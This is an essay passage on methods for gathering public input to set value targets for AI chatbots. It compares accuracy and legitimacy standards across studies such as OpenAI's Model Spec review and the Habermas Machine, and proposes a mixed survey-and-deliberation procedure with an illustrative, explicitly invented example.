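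OpenAI came closer to measuring accuracy in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model instructed to apply its rulebook, the Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

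The 80% agreement may overstate the Spec's contribution. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so it could agree with people even where the text gives little guidance. A useful control would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If it still agreed with people, say, 78% of the time, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

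OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and adopted some of them, changing a rulebook in use. It also names legitimacy as a goal, and concedes that a largely automated process may not provide enough of it because people find the automated parts hard to interpret. Automation also reduced accuracy. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

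*CoVal*, OpenAI's later study of criteria for a good answer, reports that scores based on these criteria predict rankings the researchers had held back (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). This is a proper test of accuracy because the predictions could have failed, but it can't show that people held these values before the task.

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One language model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predictions to simulate an election and showed participants the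 leading statements. They ranked these themselves, criticised the winner, and ranked revised versions.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained but non-professional human mediators 56% of the time. Their positions also converged. Within a group, the larger side's lead over the smaller on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The project produced statements about British politics, not rules for a chatbot, but developers could use the same method to write a value target.

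Someone who wanted an accurate record of prior views would regard the eight points as a fault, because the process changed the views it was meant to record. Tessler and colleagues treat them as a benefit. After each question, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change of view but preferred the group's wording. The machine may have helped them express what they already thought, or they may have liked the better prose.

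Anthropic's work in 2026 separates writing rules from listening to the public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". Expert review can improve a document, but these reviewers were neither a sample of the public nor its representatives.

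Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that an AI interviewer held with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people took part in one week and answered questions about what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what scared them. A sample this large can show very precisely what the Claude users who chose to take part hope for, but it is weak evidence about people who don't use Claude. The interviewer also didn't ask anyone to decide on a rule for Claude.

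### Nine decisions

The standards sometimes recommend the same design. The table gives the purest version of each, so that the differences are easier to see.

| Decision | For accuracy | For legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who resemble the population | People with an equal chance of a seat, including those most affected |
| Who picks the questions | Researchers, by sampling real conversations | Participants and the people affected |
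| Whether to disclose the purpose | Yes, unless it distorts answers | Always |
| What the interviewer may say | Nothing that could change the view | Facts and arguments from several sides |
| Who words the result | Whoever reproduces the view best | Anyone, if the participant has a veto |
| What to do with changed answers | Find out whether the cause is error or a real change | Use the latest answer given under fair conditions |
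| How to handle disagreement | Report how people divide | Apply a rule that participants accept as fair |
| When the target expires | When a new measurement differs | On a set date, or after a petition |
| How to test success | Predict later answers and compare formats | Check that participants had real control |

### The people and the questions

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, explains recruitment using a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. It is hard for a process to combine mass participation, an equal voice for each participant, and careful discussion. A national vote lacks careful discussion, a small panel lacks mass participation, and an online forum lacks equality because organised groups can dominate it.

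Organisers who want accuracy lose almost nothing by giving up mass participation, because once a random sample of 1,000 people has answered, another million answers add little precision. Leaving most people out does make the process less legitimate, though choosing participants by lottery reduces this loss. An open invitation looks fair because anyone may come, but it makes the result less accurate. If the topic is abortion, for example, the people who care most about it will attend in the greatest numbers, and the result will misrepresent everyone else.

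Who convenes the process matters mainly for legitimacy. Anthropic found in a survey that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A distrusted company could still run an accurate survey, but it would have trouble persuading people that they, rather than the company, were deciding. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. She is writing about the pace of AI development, but her reason for wanting independence also applies to value targets.

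For accuracy, the best questions are a random sample of the situations a chatbot encounters. OpenAI chose prompts on which people could reasonably disagree, so its 80% figure is weak evidence about agreement on everyday requests. Tessler and colleagues left out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which was considerate but removed some of the hardest tests of whether people can agree.

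Under the legitimacy standard, participants need some control over the agenda, and choosing from a menu may not give them enough. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly selected American citizens choose three constitutions for AI models, and that companies seeking certain federal contracts adopt one of them. AI laboratories, research organisations and petitioners with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates, but the citizens couldn't draft their own. They could reject every candidate that hides legal options from a pregnant girl, but couldn't add a rule about her privacy that no candidate contains. Organisers of a smaller exercise could draw half of the questions at random, let participants write the other half, and report the results separately so that the random half still describes ordinary use.

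### Telling people the purpose

A participant who knows that her answers will shape a public chatbot has a reason to exaggerate. If she mildly prefers that the chatbot find the girl someone to talk to, she may claim to feel strongly about it so that her view counts for more. An organiser who cared only about accuracy might be tempted to keep the purpose vague.

Telling participants how their answers will be used can lead them to exaggerate, but it also helps accuracy, since people who don't know the purpose may answer a different question. Organisers can remove most of the incentive to exaggerate by asking people to rank options, because a ranking doesn't record how strongly they feel. The Habermas Machine aggregates rankings partly for this reason. Huang and colleagues told participants that their statements would become rules for training a chatbot, and Anthropic says it tells people before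 an interview how it plans to use their responses.

### Neutrality or exposure to reasons

The conflict over what an interviewer may say is much harder to remove. To record what a participant already thinks, the interviewer should add nothing. But if the participant is setting a rule for other people, she should first hear the relevant facts and the best objections. Suppose she wants the chatbot to encourage the girl to tell her parents, and has never considered that some parents might throw their daughter out. An interviewer who adds nothing would record her view correctly, but would let her set a rule she might be ashamed of a week later.

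The Habermas Machine trials include a case where the choice of standard would change the outcome. Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Before the discussions, 39% agreed that the country should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter. Afterwards, 51% did. If a value target had covered this question, an accurate record of prior views would have contained a rule against easier entry, while a majority vote after the discussions would have produced a rule in favour of it.

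To defend the second rule, an organiser would have to show that good reasons changed people's minds, but the evidence for this is mixed. The assembly had no expert witnesses and no fact-finding stage. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and agreement within their groups did not increase. The convergence therefore seems to depend on the drafted group statements, not just on hearing what others think. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a side when more of the machine's statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring about crude bias, but a balanced statement can still persuade people because it sounds like a consensus.

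An experiment could separate the two explanations. Organisers would show some groups a statement that the machine had written for a different group discussing the same question. If these groups converged as much as groups shown their own statement, the polished statement would be causing the convergence, regardless of what their members had argued.

Organisers can reduce the conflict between accuracy and legitimacy by asking participants the same question twice, first before anyone offers a reason and again after presenting arguments from several sides. If they keep both answers, critics can see what the discussion changed. The developer still has to choose which answer to train on.

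### Wording, changed answers and disagreement

Small edits can matter under either standard. Huang and colleagues changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The new version is clearer, but it no longer covers a user who asks for help harassing someone else. The participant might have noticed this if the organisers had shown her the edit.

Organisers have a reason to ask for objections even if they care only about accuracy. In one experiment with the Habermas Machine, everybody wrote a critique, and the researchers then offered statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked the statements from that version higher. An open answer box can also improve accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish what an AI system should do by default from what it should do on request, which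 they cannot express by picking one of two replies.

When a participant's answer changes between two sessions, an organiser aiming for accuracy has to find out why. The organiser should measure again if the participant made a slip, and record the new answer if they really changed their mind. Under the legitimacy standard, the reason matters less as long as the conditions were fair, because people are entitled to change their minds without explaining themselves. But the organiser should still check how the participant reached the new answer before counting it, since the latest interviewer may just have been the most persuasive.

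Disagreement between people raises a different problem, because even a perfectly accurate record that 60 people want one thing and 40 another doesn't settle what a model should do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, because a statement needed strong support in both of the opinion groups that the software identified. But this requirement protects only those two groups. A religious minority making up 2% of participants, spread evenly across both, could oppose a rule unanimously and barely affect its score.

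The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight when it revised its group statements. In groups that disagreed at the start, the minority averaged 29% of members. Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions had 29% of the weight in the first draft and 36% after the critiques. The first draft was therefore a more accurate summary of the group, but participants preferred the revised one, perhaps because they thought that people who had lost the main point deserved something in return. An organiser who aims only for accuracy has no reason to make such a concession, but one who aims for fairness may.

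Even a fair voting rule depends on accurate predictions. The machine chooses among drafts by predicting how each member would rank them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* argues that fairness requires these predictions to be equally accurate for everyone, and warns that language models may misread people who write in non-standard English. If the model predicts one member's rankings correctly 90% of the time and another's 60% of the time, the two do not have equal votes, even though the system counts their predicted rankings equally.

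### Expiry and tests of success

If a new survey gives the same results as the old one, an accurate target doesn't need to expire on grounds of accuracy. Legitimacy is still a reason for it to expire, because the population changes even when the averages don't. People who were sixteen at the first survey are adults by the next, and they had no part in the earlier panel's choice. Frazier's constitutions would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. OpenAI calls the Model Spec an evolving document and revises it as it learns from use and feedback. This helps keep it up to date, but the company decides when to revise it.

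Organisers can find out between surveys that a target has stopped working. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a diary of moments when a response didn't fit the situation, and then discussed the entries in workshops. They argue that users and systems keep working out alignment during use. Diaries from 12 researchers are too little evidence to justify revising a public target, but a larger set could show where to look for problems. Someone would then have to check whether the target was out of date or the model was failing to follow it.

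A process that aims for accuracy can be tested by how well its results predict people's answers, as in *CoVal*, and ideally those answers are given weeks later and in another format. Legitimacy is harder to test because participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of it. One practical test is to ask how many rules would be different if the participants had voted the other way. If none would be, the participants didn't have control, even if they enjoyed the process.

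### A mixed procedure

An organiser can use both standards by finding out which answers people already hold steadily, and asking them to decide the rest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask everyone each question in two formats, first as a choice between two finished chatbot replies and then as a choice between two written rules, reversing the order for half of the participants. The interviewer offers no reasons.
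2. Repeat both formats six weeks later.
3. Call a person's answer stable if she takes the same side all four times. If one side's stable supporters are a majority of all participants, record its answer as a finding.
4. Send every other question to an informed deliberation open to all the participants, and record the result as a decision, together with the vote, the date and the earlier answers.

Critics can tell from the label, "finding" or "decision", what kind of objection would count. A finding is a claim about what people think, so a better measurement can refute it. A decision is something people did, so critics can't refute it by showing that people used to think otherwise, though they can object that the organisers deceived or excluded someone, or ask for a new vote.

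Suppose 100 people answer three questions about the girl who is considering an abortion:

- **Law:** Should the chatbot tell her where abortion is legal if she asks?
- **Parents:** Should it suggest that she tell her parents if she hasn't mentioned them?
- **First step:** Should it begin by offering to find her someone who has faced the same decision (Companion), or by helping her work out what she thinks (Reflection)?

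All the figures in this example are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| People out of 100 (illustrative) | Law | Parents | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable for the first answer | 78 (yes) | 44 (yes) | 20 (Companion) |
| Stable for the second answer | 10 (no) | 42 (no) | 16 (Reflection) |
| Answer depends on the format, both times | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Other changes | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Label in the target | Finding | Decision | Decision |

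The question about the law is easy because the result would be 78 to 22 even if all 12 people with unstable answers really opposed telling her. The organisers record a finding and don't need to discuss the question further.

On the question about parents, 86 people have stable answers, but neither side has a majority. More careful measurement would not help, because the disagreement is real. Few of them change their minds in the deliberation, but 71 vote for a rule that the chatbot should ask whether there is an adult she trusts. The organisers record this as a decision and keep the 44 to 42 split beside it, so that nobody can later cite the 71 votes as evidence that people agreed about parents.

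The last question shows why the procedure uses two formats. The 28 people whose answers depend on the format choose Companion when they compare replies and Reflection when they compare rules. Perhaps the sample reply sounds warm, while the written rule makes them think about the girl's independence. If the 36 people who changed in other ways divide evenly each time, a survey that used only replies would show a 66 to 34 majority for Companion, and one that used only rules would show a 62 to 38 majority for Reflection. Repeating either survey six weeks later would seem to confirm its result.

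For the deliberation, participants spend two days hearing from a helpline worker, a privacy expert and women who have faced the decision. Afterwards, 57 vote that the chatbot should ask the girl which kind of help she would prefer, an option that neither format had offered, while 26 vote for Companion and 17 for Reflection. The organisers contact everyone again six weeks later. If 50 of the 57 still support their choice, the result stands. If only 25 do, the organisers should reopen the question, because something about those two days probably swayed people temporarily.

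All 100 people can take part in that vote. Excluding the 36 with stable answers would deny them a say because they had already made up their minds, and letting only those 36 vote would leave the rule to about a third of the panel.

### Weak points of the mixed procedure

Stable answers may reflect lasting prejudices. In the imaginary town where nearly everyone wants a chatbot to hide legal options from unmarried women, people would give the same answer four times and the procedure would record it without any discussion. People therefore hear reasons when they are wavering or divided but not when they are most united, which may be when they most need to hear an objection. It is honest to call the result a finding, since that means only that people hold the view, but a model trained on it would still hide legal options from unmarried women.

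Organisers could let a fifth of the participants, or a group that the rule affects, send any finding to deliberation. They could also set limits that no result may override. Both changes would make the procedure a less accurate record of what people thought beforehand, but they seem worth making in a case like the town's.

The first session may also make people's answers stable, as it did in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments with noises. To check, organisers could ask a second group of 100 people only at the later date. If this group splits between the sides in the same proportions as the first, the first session probably didn't create the overall pattern, though it may still have made individuals less likely to change their answers.

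Unstable answers may come from inattention. A participant who clicks through the questions looks much like one who is torn between Companion and Reflection, and a two-day deliberation is an expensive way to tell them apart. The survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed had about 20 questions, and half of the respondents finished it within 13 minutes. Before convening a deliberation, organisers should repeat the questions once for people with irregular answers, have them confirm each choice, and invite a short explanation. If the 36 irregular answers on the first step fell to 10, carelessness would have caused most of the problem. Some people may be careless because they don't mind what the chatbot does, and the procedure should let them say so.

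Somebody must also decide how consistent a stable answer has to be. Suppose everyone has a settled view but gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that all four answers agree is

0.89⁴ + 0.11⁴ ≈ 0.63

so the strict rule would misclassify 37 of 100 people with settled views as unstable. If three matching answers out of four were enough, about 94 of the 100 would pass. But the looser rule also lets through more people who have no view and toss a coin each time. About 13 in 100 of them would pass the strict test by luck, and about 63 in 100 would pass the looser one. Organisers can reduce both errors by asking more often, though participants will get bored and drop out.

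Whoever sets the threshold for a finding has some control over the results. At a bare majority, the rule about the law enters the target without debate. If a company disliked that rule, it could require 80 stable supporters instead of 51, and the question would go to a deliberation where the rule might lose. A company that liked the rule would have the opposite incentive. Organisers can limit this by fixing the thresholds before they see any answers and publishing the results that other thresholds would have produced. They could also ask the participants to approve the thresholds at the start, but then even the findings would depend partly on a decision.
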